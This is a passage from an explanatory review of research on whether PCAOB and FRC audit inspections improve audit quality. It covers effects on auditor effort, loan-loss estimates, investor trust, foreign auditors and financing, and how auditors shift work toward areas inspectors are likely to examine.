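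Gipper and colleagues also tested some rival explanations. The effect was, if anything, smaller among Arthur Andersen's former clients, where it should have been greatest if companies had become more open out of fear after Enron. Companies without one of the new audits of internal controls showed more change, although they should have shown little if those audits explained the effect. Trading around the publication of annual reports also increased.

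These checks make it likely that PCAOB inspection increased investors' trust, but they cannot show that the trust was justified. Investors do not see audit files, and they might believe audits have improved simply because there is a new regulator. In the 2016 version of their paper, Gipper and colleagues argue that measuring audit work instead has its own flaw, because longer hours and more findings don't show that anybody trusts the accounts more, and a finding may even reduce trust in the company concerned. They describe three steps, in which inspectors find real weaknesses, auditors improve their work beyond the audits inspected, and investors learn of the improvement. They collected examples of each step, but their test measures only the last. They also say they have not weighed the benefits of inspection against its costs.

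Investors seem to treat individual inspection results as informative. In *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper on the PCAOB's website, Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues studied audit firms with so few listed clients that readers could guess which company an inspection report was about. The share prices of those companies rose after a clean report and fell after a deficient one. Where readers could not link a result to a company, prices did not react. This contrast suggests that the market does not ignore inspection reports, although clients of such small firms are not typical and the price changes again measure only what investors believed.

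### Inspection every year or every three years

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 clients every year and the rest every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) compares small and midsize firms on both sides of that line. Clients of firms inspected yearly had significantly better audits and paid significantly higher fees. The measures of quality included restatements, warnings that a company might not survive, and whether clients met or just beat profit targets.

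A firm with 150 listed clients differs from a firm with five in many ways besides how often it is inspected. It can afford more training and technical specialists, and it probably attracts different companies. The study partly addresses this by matching similar clients of the two kinds of firm, and by following firms that moved from three-yearly to yearly inspection. The second check is more persuasive because it compares each firm with itself before and after the move. But a firm moves to yearly inspection only because it has gained clients, and a growing firm may be hiring experts and raising its fees anyway.

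The cleanest test would compare firms just below the 100-client line with firms just above it, because they should otherwise be similar. But there are too few such firms. Even recently, only eight American firms outside the global networks had enough clients to be inspected every year, so one or two unusual firms could determine the result. The study therefore offers at best suggestive evidence on whether more frequent inspection improves audits.

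### Loan-loss allowances

Audit quality can be tested more directly with an estimate such as a bank's loan-loss allowance, because later events show roughly how much the bank lost. Stuber and Hogan (2021), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?*, examined whether allowances became more accurate after inspectors criticised an audit firm's work on them. When inspectors had more findings about a firm's work on allowances, the allowances of its publicly listed clients became more conservative and less accurate.

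In the earlier example, the bank reported an allowance of $120 million and its own model produced $140 million. Suppose its auditor, after a bad inspection, insists on the full $140 million, and the bank then loses $122 million. The allowance is now $18 million too high, whereas the old one would have been $2 million too low. The auditor is still safer, because an inspector can easily criticise it for accepting an unsupported reduction in the allowance but is probably less likely to complain that the bank was too prudent.

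Stuber and Hogan also examined private companies, whose audits the PCAOB does not inspect, and found no sign that auditors had responded to inspection findings in those audits. If a firm had learned a better way to check loan losses, it would presumably have used it for all its bank clients. A change confined to audits that the PCAOB might inspect looks more like a response to inspection risk, and Stuber and Hogan suggest that firms manage that risk in ways that may reduce audit quality. Another possible explanation is that private banks were unwilling to pay for the extra work.

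One reason for caution is that allowances and losses differ for reasons nobody could foresee. A large allowance that looks inaccurate when the economy does better than expected might look wise in a recession. Comparing audits with more and fewer findings removes some of this luck, but not if inspectors made most of their findings just before a period of light losses. Findings may also have been most common at firms whose clients had the hardest loans to value.

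Stricter auditing can also affect which loans banks make. Ege, Nicoletti and Stuber (2025), in *Auditor Scrutiny of Loan Loss Estimates and Bank Lending*, again used inspection findings on allowances to identify auditors who had become stricter. Stricter scrutiny was associated with larger allowances for residential mortgages and consumer loans, but not for commercial property and business loans. The banks then shifted their lending away from the first group, which had become less attractive relative to other loans.

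Banks tend to estimate losses on thousands of similar mortgages with a single model, while a large business loan may need its own assessment. Auditors may find it easier to push for a higher number in a model than to dispute a banker's view of a particular borrower. The larger allowances were an improvement only if the earlier ones were too small, which Ege and colleagues did not set out to measure. If the earlier ones were adequate, some households may have found it harder to borrow because auditors wanted to avoid criticism.

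### What inspectors say has changed

None of these studies observed an audit. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, including the United States, who see the files and question the auditors. The 170 were 27 per cent of the boards' inspection staff. Asked how auditors responded to feedback, the following shares said that each change happened "frequently" or "very frequently":

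| Response by auditors | Share of inspectors |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Training across the firm | 83% |
| More audit work or testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of managers' estimates | 64% |
| Removing weaker partners from public company audits | 39% |
| Changing how the firm pays partners | 30% |

Most inspectors therefore believe that auditors test more, but a considerably larger share see extra documentation, so some of the hours in Aobdia's result could have gone into writing up the same work more fully. Nearly two-thirds of the inspectors also reported closer scrutiny of estimates, but this need not make the estimates more accurate, as the banks' allowances showed.

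Inspectors have an interest in believing that their work is useful, so Hanlon and Shroff compared the inspectors' answers with abnormal accruals in companies' accounts. Inspections were associated with smaller abnormal accruals, which usually indicate better reporting, and the association was stronger in countries where inspectors reported more testing, more training or the removal of weak partners. This makes it less likely that the answers were wishful thinking. But the researchers averaged the answers for each board, so the test compares at most 20 boards, which also differ in many other ways.

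Four-fifths of the inspectors agreed that auditors respond because they don't want criticism in the inspection report, and 74 per cent that they want to avoid enforcement and fines. A cross-country study described by Amsterdam Business School gives some support to both explanations. It found that setting up public oversight boards raised audit quality, and there was some evidence that publishing findings and having enforcement powers contributed. However, fear of criticism can improve auditors' work or only make it look safer, and some inspectors surveyed think auditors care more about keeping fees low than about raising quality.

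Hanlon and Shroff also judged that earlier research, most of it on the PCAOB, showed on balance that inspections improve audits. Their verdict was more favourable than the one DeFond and Lennox had given five years before. Several of the studies Hanlon and Shroff cite, including those by Aobdia and by Gipper and colleagues, appeared in journals during those five years.

### Why the results differ

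The studies disagree partly because they measured different things, and each measure could improve while the accounts became no more accurate.

| Study | Sign of improvement | How it could appear without more accurate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Aobdia | More hours | Teams spend the time on documentation |
| Aobdia | Fewer restatements | Errors remain, but nobody discovers them |
| DeFond and Lennox | More adverse opinions on controls | Auditors become more suspicious of every client |
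| Gipper and colleagues | Stronger price response to profits | Investors overestimate what inspection achieves |
| *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* | More warnings about a company's survival | Auditors use warnings to protect themselves |
| Stuber and Hogan | Allowances closer to actual losses | A careless estimate happens to be right |

Stuber and Hogan's measure is the closest to correctness, and it produced the unfavourable result. However, it covers only one estimate in one industry, and that estimate is especially subjective. The result may not apply to items such as cash balances, which auditors can't push above their true amount to be on the safe side.

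More careful work and less accurate estimates can also go together. The average squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance. Suppose a bank's allowances are right on average but typically miss by $10 million in either direction. After a critical inspection, the auditor tests the data properly, which cuts the scatter to $6 million, and then insists on an extra $10 million for safety. The typical error becomes

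√(10² + 6²) ≈ $11.7 million

The auditor has worked harder and caught more mistakes, but the allowance is less accurate. Aobdia's measures would capture the extra hours but probably not the extra caution, because accounting rules do not normally require a company to restate an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

The studies also cover different changes in inspection. Gipper and colleagues measured what happened when public inspection replaced peer review, a large change made when trust in auditors was very low. Aobdia, DeFond and Lennox, and Stuber and Hogan measured responses to particular findings once public inspection was in place. Inspection could be well worth having even if one more criticism of a bank's allowance does harm. For the same reason, the increase in investors' trust from 2003 onwards is weak evidence of whether making today's inspections stricter or more frequent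 would increase it further.

Overall, there is strong evidence that inspections changed what auditors do. The evidence that they made accounts more accurate is weaker but still favourable. It rests mainly on a later fall in restatements and a rise in adverse opinions given to companies with misstated accounts. Restatements fell only for audits that inspectors had faulted, and audit quality fell after a clean inspection, which was the more common result. The rise in adverse opinions extended across a firm's clients, whether or not inspectors had read their audits.

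Random selection could remove much of the remaining doubt. In recent years the PCAOB has randomly selected about a fifth of its inspections at the largest firms. Those audits should not differ systematically from the eligible audits that were not selected, so any later difference between the two groups would be an effect of being inspected, whatever the inspectors found. In the interview with Kellogg Insight, Aobdia recommends more random inspection, arguing that unpredictability would discourage auditors from relaxing after a pass.

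Restatements would be too rare to serve as the outcome in a study of randomly inspected audits. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the restatement rate from 10 per cent to 8 would require about 1,700 such audits, even with an unlimited number of others for comparison. If a fifth of the 312 inspected audits that the Center for Audit Quality counted at the six largest firms in 2025 were selected at random, collecting that many would take 27 years. A study that measured audit hours, or the accuracy of estimates that later events can check, would give an answer much sooner.

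## Evidence from the UK and from cross-border inspections

Every American firm that audits listed companies is subject to PCAOB inspection, so researchers studying US firms can only compare those inspected at different times or with different results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also covers foreign auditors of companies listed in the US. The PCAOB began inspecting these auditors in 2005, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in, so researchers can compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who did not.

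### Countries that kept inspectors out

China and several European countries refused the PCAOB access, citing conflicts with their own laws and concerns about sovereignty (Song, 2012, *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality*). Companies in those countries could still sell shares to American investors, and in 2010 the PCAOB published a list of the 437 companies affected. The SEC later took action against Deloitte's Shanghai firm for withholding its working papers on Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese company under investigation for possible accounting fraud.

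*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared US-listed foreign companies whose auditors were open to PCAOB inspection with those whose auditors were not. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed less earnings management, in which managers adjust the accounts to reach the profit they want. The two sets of auditors did not observably differ before PCAOB inspections began. An earlier version, *Blind Spots*, treats access as "akin to the threat of inspection", so the comparison measures the effect of knowing that inspectors may come, whether or not they have.

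The countries differ in many ways besides inspection, such as their legal traditions, their stock markets and how easily shareholders can sue. These lasting differences can't easily explain a gap that appeared only after inspections began, but changes that affected one group of countries more than the other could. For example, if many young, risky Chinese companies listed in the US during those years, earnings management would have worsened in the closed group for reasons unrelated to inspection. But risky companies should also get more warnings that they might not survive, and auditors in the closed countries gave fewer.

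Local audit regulation was changing too. A 2006 EU directive required public oversight of auditors, which may have improved audits in the European countries that did not allow PCAOB inspections. That would have made the PCAOB's effect look smaller. Lamoreaux found a positive effect both in countries with a local audit regulator and in countries without one.

The number of warnings about a company's survival is the weakest of the three measures, because auditors may issue such warnings to protect themselves, as Aobdia suspected. The increase in reported control weaknesses is more convincing, partly because DeFond and Lennox found the same response to inspection findings in the US.

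Song compared 402 of the companies on the PCAOB's list, from 21 countries, with companies whose auditors were in countries the PCAOB had inspected. The listed companies had larger abnormal accruals, and their share prices were less closely related to their accounts. The comparison covers only 2005 to 2010, so it cannot rule out earlier differences. Song also found that abnormal accruals fell among foreign auditors' clients after the auditors' first inspection. A worldwide improvement in accounting could explain that fall, though lasting differences between countries could not.

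The benefits Song found were concentrated in common-law countries, among Big 4 clients, and where the PCAOB had inspected jointly with the local authorities. Local inspectors may have made the inspections better, or countries that agreed to joint inspections may have had auditors who were better able to improve.

In 2022, under threat of a US trading ban on its companies, China let US inspectors see its auditors' working papers. The inspectors examined eight audits by KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong, with no redactions, according to CFO Brew (2022). CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reports that they found significant deficiencies at both firms. This fits Lamoreaux's results but only slightly supports them, because inspectors tend to choose risky audits and also find deficiencies in countries that allow inspections. A more informative test would be whether Chinese companies'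 accounts have improved since 2022 relative to those of other companies.

### Clients with no American listing

When the PCAOB inspects a foreign audit firm, it reviews only the firm's audits of companies registered with the SEC. Most of the firm's other clients have no connection to the US. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied such clients in 55 countries. They found that audit quality improved after the auditor's first inspection, and that this improvement was larger than the one from the threat of inspection alone.

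This matters because inspectors could not open these files, so auditors had no reason to tidy them up for inspection. In the US, by contrast, Stuber and Hogan found no response to inspection findings in audits of private banks. One possible explanation is that a firm improves its training and methods after a first inspection, which helps all its clients, but mainly learns what inspectors dislike from another criticism of its loan-loss work.

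Nemit Shroff of MIT used the same spillover to study whether inspection helps companies raise money. Shroff looked at companies with no American listing whose auditors came under PCAOB inspection because they also had an SEC-registered client. The study compared these companies with similar ones in the same country whose auditors had no such client. Both groups operated in the same economy under the same laws, which removes the main weakness of Lamoreaux's design.

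The PCAOB takes a long time to publish its reports on foreign firms. In Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, an early draft, the average delay was 863 days. Shroff could therefore separate the effect of better accounts from the effect of investors learning that somebody had inspected the auditor:

| Period | Quality of accruals | Borrowing and investment |
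|---|---|---|
| After the inspection, before the report | Improved | No significant change |
| After the report became public | No further change | Long-term debt rose from about 8 to 8.9 per cent of assets, and yearly investment from about 4.6 to 5.1 per cent |

Companies whose accounts had improved therefore showed no measurable increase in borrowing or investment until the report appeared. Shroff acknowledges that this may be because lenders need years to notice better accounts, although earlier research had found effects on investment within a year.

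The published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019), concentrates on reports that found no deficiencies. After such a report, the auditor's clients raised extra outside capital equal to 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of assets. Between the earlier version and publication, MIT Sloan, Shroff's business school, publicised estimates of 0.5 per cent for capital and 0.3 per cent for investment, based on 35 countries from 2002 to 2014. The estimate for capital nearly tripled between versions, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

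The effects were larger for companies that were short of finance, and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. The effect on financing was also stronger where corruption was low and the rule of law strong, perhaps because lenders need both figures they can believe and courts that will enforce contracts based on them. Lenders also seem to have used more financial covenants after inspections. These are promises tied to accounting figures, such as keeping debt below three times yearly profit, so they are of little use to a lender who distrusts the figures.

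*Audit Regulation and Debt Financing* reports that, between 2005 and 2017, companies whose foreign auditors were open to inspection became more likely to issue bonds instead of taking bank loans. Unlike a bank, which can question a borrower directly, most bondholders have to rely on the published accounts.

An auditor with American clients is probably larger and better connected than one without, so Shroff's two groups were not identical. Shroff matched the companies on access to finance and growth opportunities, included only those that kept the same auditor throughout, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. These steps make the result fairly credible for the countries studied, which included India and Japan. Shroff doubts that the effects would be as large in the US, where regulation was already stronger.

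### National inspection regimes

The PCAOB might be unusually effective because it has a large budget and a foreign auditor who defies it can lose American clients. Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, tested whether other countries' regulators had similar effects, using twenty years of data and a difference-in-differences comparison. They found some evidence that setting up a board improved audits, but the result depended on how they measured audit quality and designed the test. This is probably the cross-country study that Amsterdam Business School described more favourably, so the two accounts should not count as separate evidence.

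The timing of these boards was not random either, because countries with stronger institutions and more press coverage of audit quality set them up sooner. Journalists who write about bad audits may push a government to create a regulator and also make auditors more careful. A researcher could therefore credit the regulator with an improvement that the press caused.

Regulators also differ in how strict they are. *Understanding and evaluating non-US audit regulators* compares the Canadian audit regulator with the PCAOB, which inspects some Canadian audits jointly with it. At Canada's Big 4 firms, the Canadian regulator reported a significantly lower deficiency rate. This may be because it was too close to the firms it inspects, the concern that motivated the research. But the two regulators' samples overlap only partly, and US-listed clients may be harder to audit. *Insights into auditor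 public oversight boards* adds that a regulator might be weak because it usually can't match private-sector pay and because its staff may hope for better jobs in the industry they regulate.

### Higher fees but no change of auditor

Britain is a useful place to study a national regulator because the FRC has published inspection reports on the major audit firms since 2008. In *Cost and Informativeness of Regulatory Reports*, Yuan (2021) found that when a larger share of a firm's inspected audits received poor grades, its clients' audit fees rose significantly, mostly among clients of the Big 4. Yuan thinks this probably reflects the extra work and resources needed to satisfy the FRC. DeFond and Lennox also found higher fees after poor inspection results in the United States.

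Clients were no more likely to leave a badly rated auditor. Yuan suggests that the ratings may therefore raise costs without helping companies tell good auditors from bad. That is possible, but companies have other reasons to stay. A large company has only a few firms to choose from, and some may already do consulting work for it that would compromise their independence. Companies also change auditors so rarely that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

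The ratings are also a poor guide to any particular audit, because they come from small, risk-based samples. The FRC warns readers not to extrapolate from them to all of a firm's audits. An audit committee chair who has read the FRC's confidential report on the company's own audit could sensibly ignore a percentage based on other companies' audits. So Yuan's result is good evidence that clients don't act on firm-wide ratings, but weak evidence that the inspections are uninformative.

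### Lower materiality

Materiality is the size of error that an auditor treats as important. British auditors state the figure in their audit reports, so researchers can see whether it changes. A lower figure should mean more testing. Suppose a company's customers owe it £200 million, and the auditor wants a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false invoice if the false ones add up to £5 million. If larger invoices are proportionately more likely to enter the sample, each draw has a 5/200 chance of picking a false one. The auditor then needs a sample of *n* invoices, where

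(1 − 5/200)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives about 118 invoices. If the auditor lowers materiality to £4 million, the sample rises to about 148, a quarter more work.

*FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment* covers listed UK companies from 2017 to 2022 and reports that auditors lowered materiality after an inspection. The same office also lowered materiality in its other audits, which the FRC had not inspected. But audit quality did not improve, and the paper interprets the lower materiality as "symbolic compliance".

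Auditors knew that the FRC cared about materiality. In December 2017 the FRC published a review of the subject, which covered the methods of eight firms and parts of 32 audits, according to IAS Plus' *FRC publishes the results of its audit quality thematic review on materiality* (2017). Changing the materiality figure would therefore have been a very visible way for an auditor to look more careful.

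But auditors could also have done all the extra testing without measurably improving audit quality. Larger samples help auditors find false invoices, but the more serious inspection findings often concern estimates. In the bank example, the specialist's range for loan losses was $35 million wide. Lowering materiality from $5 million to $4 million would not have narrowed that range or made anyone test the loan grades. Common measures of audit quality are also crude and could miss a small improvement.

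### No extra effort on average

The third British study is the most discouraging for the FRC. In *The Impact of the FRC Audit Inspection Program on Audit Effort*, Ai, Livne and colleagues (2025) measured effort by audit fees, materiality and key audit matters (the areas the auditor's report describes as most significant).

Ai and colleagues first looked at priority sectors, the industries the FRC announces in advance as a focus for inspection. If auditors feared inspection, they should have worked harder on clients in those sectors than on other clients, but the study found no sign of this. Ai and colleagues conclude that auditors do not feel threatened when a client is in a priority sector. Being in one may raise the chance of inspection only slightly, say from 5 to 8 per cent, and auditors of FTSE 350 companies expect an inspection every few years anyway.

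The study then looked at audits that the FRC had actually inspected. On average, auditors did not put in more effort afterwards, and the accounts did not generally get better. However, reporting quality was higher for large clients in priority sectors whose auditors did put in more effort. This suggests that extra work can help, although a large company that pays for more auditing may also have better accountants of its own.

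These results seem to contradict the other two British studies. Yuan found higher fees and Ai and colleagues did not, but they made different comparisons. Yuan related a firm's poor grades to fees across its clients, while Ai and colleagues compared audits the FRC had inspected with audits it had not. If a firm responds to bad grades by doing more work on every audit, the increase will appear in Yuan's comparison but not in one between the firm's inspected and uninspected audits.

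The studies disagree more directly about materiality, because both examined it after inspections. Spillovers within an office could again be part of the reason. If an office cuts materiality by 10 per cent on an inspected audit and by 8 per cent on its other audits, comparing them shows a difference of only 2 percentage points. The studies may also have covered different companies or adjusted differently for size. Both found that the quality of audits or accounts did not generally improve after an FRC inspection.

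### Why the British results look weaker

Sample size explains some of the difference from the American studies. The FRC inspected 116 audits in 2025/26, while the PCAOB inspected 780 in 2025. But small samples alone would not hide a large effect. Six years of British inspections at the recent rate would cover about 700 audits. If yearly fee changes varied between audits with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average for 700 audits would have a margin of error of about 2 points (1.96 × 25/√700). Aobdia found that hours rose 9 per cent after a critical inspection. If fees rose by that much at every inspected audit, a study of 700 should easily detect it.

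Most inspected audits pass, however, and Aobdia found that auditors reduced their hours after passing. The FRC has published lists of the audits it reviewed, such as those in its 2018/19 cycle, but it keeps each audit's grade confidential, so researchers using these lists can't separate the audits that passed from those that failed. If fees rose by 9 per cent on the fifth of audits that failed and fell by 2.25 per cent on the rest, the average change would be zero. The British finding of no effect on average is therefore compatible with Aobdia's results.

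The studies also use different measures. Aobdia had confidential records of the hours that audit teams worked, while the British studies rely on fees and published reports. Fees can stay flat while hours rise, because a firm may agree its fee before it knows how much work an audit will need, or absorb the extra cost to keep the client.

Weaker sanctions could also have affected the British results. FRC inspections seldom lead to a formal investigation, and inspectors in many countries say auditors respond because they fear criticism and fines. But PCAOB inspections don't usually lead to fines either, and the PCAOB also conceals the names of the companies whose audits it criticises. None of the British studies compares stronger sanctions with weaker ones, so they can't show whether tougher penalties would have changed the results.

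The difference in starting points is probably more important. Lamoreaux, Fung and colleagues, and Shroff studied auditors as they became subject to PCAOB inspection, and Shroff found the largest effects where no local regulator inspected auditors. The British studies cover auditors who had been independently inspected for years. Another inspection would change less because these firms had already made the easier improvements.

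The FRC's new approach to supervision will reduce the number of inspections, as Hinks (2026) reports in *FRC unveils details of audit regulation changes*. The British studies are weak evidence that little will be lost, because they compare inspected audits with uninspected ones, and the auditors in both groups knew that the FRC might open their files. Lamoreaux's comparison is closer to what happens when auditors face no chance of inspection, and it found that auditors whom inspectors could not reach did worse. The FRC will still inspect audits, but less often, and no study yet shows how far the chance of inspection can fall before auditors become less careful.

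## How auditors shifted effort towards what inspectors check

Regulators choose which audits to inspect, and which areas of each audit, mainly by risk, and they announce many of their priorities, so auditors can often guess where inspectors will look. Auditors may then work hardest there, even if the accounts are more likely to be wrong somewhere else.

### Dividing 100 hours between two accounts

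Auditing standards require auditors to do the most work where a material misstatement is most likely. An auditor who expects an inspection also has to think about inspection risk, the chance that inspectors will read and criticise a particular audit or area. If the budget is fixed, hours spent reducing one risk are not available for the other.

Suppose an auditor has 100 hours left for two of a manufacturer's accounts. The figure for stock has a 20 per cent chance of containing a material error. The figure for receivables, the money customers owe, has a 5 per cent chance. Every 20 hours of work on an account halves the chance that the auditor would miss an error in it. If the auditor spends *h* hours on stock and the rest on receivables, the average number of errors missed per audit is

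0.20 × 2^(−*h*/20) + 0.05 × 2^(−(100 − *h*)/20)

The auditor misses the fewest errors, about 3.5 per 100 audits, by spending 70 hours on stock and 30 on receivables. At that split, an extra hour on either account would reduce missed errors by the same amount.

Now suppose the regulator has announced a focus on receivables. There is a 60 per cent chance that inspectors will read that part of the file and no chance that they will read the part on stock. Every 20 hours of work also halves the chance that inspectors who read it will find fault, and the auditor minds a criticism a quarter as much as a missed error. The weight on receivables rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.20, the same as the weight on stock, so the auditor spends 50 hours on each.

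The auditor now misses 4.4 errors per 100 audits, a quarter more than before. But the inspectors find fault with only 18 per cent of the receivables work they read, down from 35 per cent. An outsider who saw only the inspection results would think auditing had improved.

With about 13 extra hours, the auditor could satisfy the inspectors without missing more errors than at the start. So when inspectors focus on the wrong areas, they do the most harm where firms can't or won't add hours.

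### The value of a clean record

The auditor in this example thinks only about the next inspection. But regulators look harder at firms with poor records, so a finding this year also makes the following inspection riskier. In *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, Liu and Matsuno (2026) built a mathematical model to separate fear of the current inspection, which they call static deterrence, from fear of closer scrutiny later, which they call dynamic deterrence.

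In the model, an audit firm chooses high or low effort each year. Its work has a deficiency with probability π₁ if effort is high and π₀ if effort is low. Inspectors detect and report an existing deficiency with probability *q*, which depends on whether the firm's last inspection was clean. High effort costs the firm η, and a reported deficiency costs it θ in reputation, penalties and time. If the firm cares only about this year, high effort is worth its cost on average when

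θ*q*(π₀ − π₁) > η

Liu and Matsuno illustrate this with θ = 2, η = 0.5, π₀ = 0.6 and π₁ = 0.2. In one of their policies, *q* is 0.23 for a firm with a clean record and 0.90 for a firm with a poor one. The benefit of high effort is then 2 × 0.23 × 0.4 = 0.18 for the clean firm, well below the cost of 0.5, and 0.72 for the firm with a poor record. The cost of effort varies randomly, so some clean firms choose high effort anyway. With these numbers, 42 per cent of clean firms choose high effort in the last year of a two-year version, compared with 55 per cent of firms with a poor record. This fits Aobdia's finding that audit teams relaxed after passing an inspection.

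In the first year, a clean firm also has a record to protect. High effort lowers its chance of a reported deficiency by 0.23 × 0.4, or about 9 percentage points. Starting the second year with a clean record instead of a poor one is worth 0.54 to the firm, and the model discounts next year's costs by 5 per cent. Dynamic deterrence therefore adds

0.95 × 0.23 × 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ 0.05

to the benefit of high effort, which raises the share of firms working hard from 42 to 43 per cent.

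Liu and Matsuno compare this policy with one that sets *q* at 0.27 for every firm. Over the two years, the record-based policy uses 3 per cent less monitoring, produces 1 per cent more effort and leads to 4 per cent fewer reported deficiencies. But most of the fall in reported deficiencies happens because inspectors examine clean firms less closely, and actual deficiencies fall by less than half a per cent. Because few firms have a poor record at any one time, cutting *q* by only four percentage points for clean firms required raising it by 63 points for the others.

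These numbers are invented. Liu and Matsuno have not yet carried out their proposed study on real data, so the paper does not show how strong either motive is in practice. They plan to estimate θ/η, which they call the "price" auditors put on avoiding a finding.

Effort will be hard to measure, because nobody outside the audit team sees it. The researchers propose to label a firm hard-working if it spends more hours than the number, size and industries of its clients would predict, and to start by assuming that this label is right 70 per cent of the time. If 46 per cent of firms earned the label, the true share of hard-working firms would be (0.46 − 0.30)/0.40, or 40 per cent. If the label were right only 60 per cent of the time, the true share would be 30 per cent. They intend to report results for several levels of accuracy to show how much the estimated share depends on this assumption.

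The model gives each firm a single level of effort, so it can't show a firm favouring one client over another. Experiments can.

### Experiments on where effort goes

In Bhaskar's (2020) *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, 105 undergraduates played auditors with two clients each. The riskier client's accounts had a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, and the safer client's 20 per cent. In each of 20 rounds, the students could spend up to six units of effort, with at least one on each client. They then received a signal about whether each client's accounts were right and decided whether to approve them. More effort made the signal less likely to miss an error.

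About half the students also faced inspections. In each round, a review board had a 50 per cent chance of examining one of their clients, and 95 per cent of the time it chose the riskier one. Students paid a penalty if they had put in less than the maximum effort, and at the end the experimenter read everyone's penalties aloud. The penalties were so small that a student who cared only about money would have spent three units on each client with or without inspections.

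Bhaskar excluded nine students who had misunderstood the payoffs. The table gives unadjusted averages for the other 96. A "bad approval" means approving accounts after a signal that they were wrong. Such signals were 90 per cent accurate, so students lost 2,700 points on average for a bad approval, compared with 500 for rejecting the accounts.

| | Without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
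| Effort on the riskier client | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the safer client | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Bad approvals, riskier client | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Bad approvals, safer client | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Inspections raised effort on the riskier client by almost a third, and the slight fall in effort on the safer client could easily be due to chance. The inspected students spent 5.65 of the six available units of effort, so on average they did not have to take effort from the safer client, and the harm to that client came from worse decisions.

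The increase in bad approvals for the safer client was marginally significant (*p* = 0.064). But in an earlier version with 44 students, the rate rose from 2 to 19 per cent. The warning in that version was always correct, so students who ignored it knowingly approved wrong accounts.

Bhaskar attributes the bad decisions to anxiety, which psychologists have found narrows people's attention to whatever they feel threatened by. Students who felt more inspection pressure over the riskier client reported more anxiety, and students who were more anxious made more bad approvals. However, the inspected group was not significantly more anxious overall than the other group. The students also reported their anxiety only after the last round, so the bad decisions may have caused the anxiety. This is less likely because the result held after Bhaskar adjusted for each student's earnings. The evidence that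 inspections redirected effort is stronger than the evidence that anxiety led to bad decisions.

In a third version, 42 students could spend seven units of effort instead of six, and both effects disappeared. This suggests that a tight budget is part of the cause, although the group was small enough that a modest effect could have been missed. The students could also predict inspections far better than real auditors can, because in each round the riskier client had a 47.5 per cent chance of inspection and the safer one 2.5 per cent.

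Experienced auditors behave similarly when they plan work on individual accounts. *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024) reports an experiment with 182 of them, in which researchers varied an account's inspection risk but kept its risk of misstatement the same. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, auditors planned about seven more hours on receivables when the inspection risk was high. They made the same mistake as the manufacturer's auditor by taking hours from accounts that inspectors were less likely to read, even where those accounts had a high risk of misstatement.

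*The Effect of Anticipated Inspection Focus on Audit Effort*, a paper presented at a 2017 conference, found that auditors did more work even in an area without a high risk of misstatement if they expected inspectors to focus on it. This narrowed the difference in effort between high-risk and normal accounts.

Thinking about inspection may change how risky a client seems. In a thesis experiment, *Investigating the effects of post-audit review salience on auditor judgments*, 48 auditors planned an audit with a PCAOB inspection in mind, an internal review in mind, or neither. Those with a review in mind budgeted more hours and higher fees. They also rated the client as riskier and in worse financial condition, but their judgements were no more conservative. Auditors may therefore believe that the client's risk explains their extra work when it is partly a response to the inspector.

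Inspection risk can also correct a lapse in effort. US rules require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to hand it over after a fixed term. The dissertation *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* found in an experiment that experienced auditors cut their effort in the year before the handover. A high risk of PCAOB inspection offset the cut, leaving no significant net change.

All these experiments measured auditors' decisions in invented cases. They show that auditors respond to inspection risk when somebody tells them how high it is, but in practice auditors have to guess the risk.

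### Guessing which audits inspectors will choose

Many audit partners try to predict which of their audits will be inspected. Bhaskar describes a 2013 survey by Houston and Stefaniak of 107 partners at large firms, all of whom had been through at least one PCAOB inspection. A majority said they tried to predict the PCAOB's selections. An earlier paper by Stefaniak and Houston, cited in the thesis on review salience, put the share who "can or try to" anticipate the choice at 62 per cent for PCAOB inspections and 63 per cent for their own firm's internal reviews. Even partners who guess wrong move hours towards the audits they expect to be inspected.

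Public information helps partners guess what inspectors will check. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, by Aobdia, Li and colleagues, used records of which company filings the PCAOB's staff opened on the SEC's website between 2007 and 2016. The searches peaked in working hours and dipped around lunchtime, as expected if people were reading the documents. Reports on smaller audit firms came out slightly sooner when staff had searched more before the inspection, which suggests inspectors used the filings to prepare.

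Across 46,101 annual observations of companies, inspectors paid more attention to large, prominent clients and to signs of trouble. Other things being equal, searches were about 90 per cent more frequent if a company had changed auditor or had a material weakness in its controls, and 40 per cent more frequent if it had restated its accounts. Searches were about twice as frequent for companies incorporated in Nevada, which has a reputation for lenient company law. Banks that took government rescue money attracted extra searches in 2008 and 2009, but not in later years. An audit partner knows all these facts about a client and reads the same news as the inspectors.

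The researchers also built a model to predict which audits would be inspected. For KPMG's clients in 2016, it had an AUC of 0.961, which means that for a random pair of one inspected and one uninspected audit, it gave the inspected one a higher score about 96 per cent of the time.

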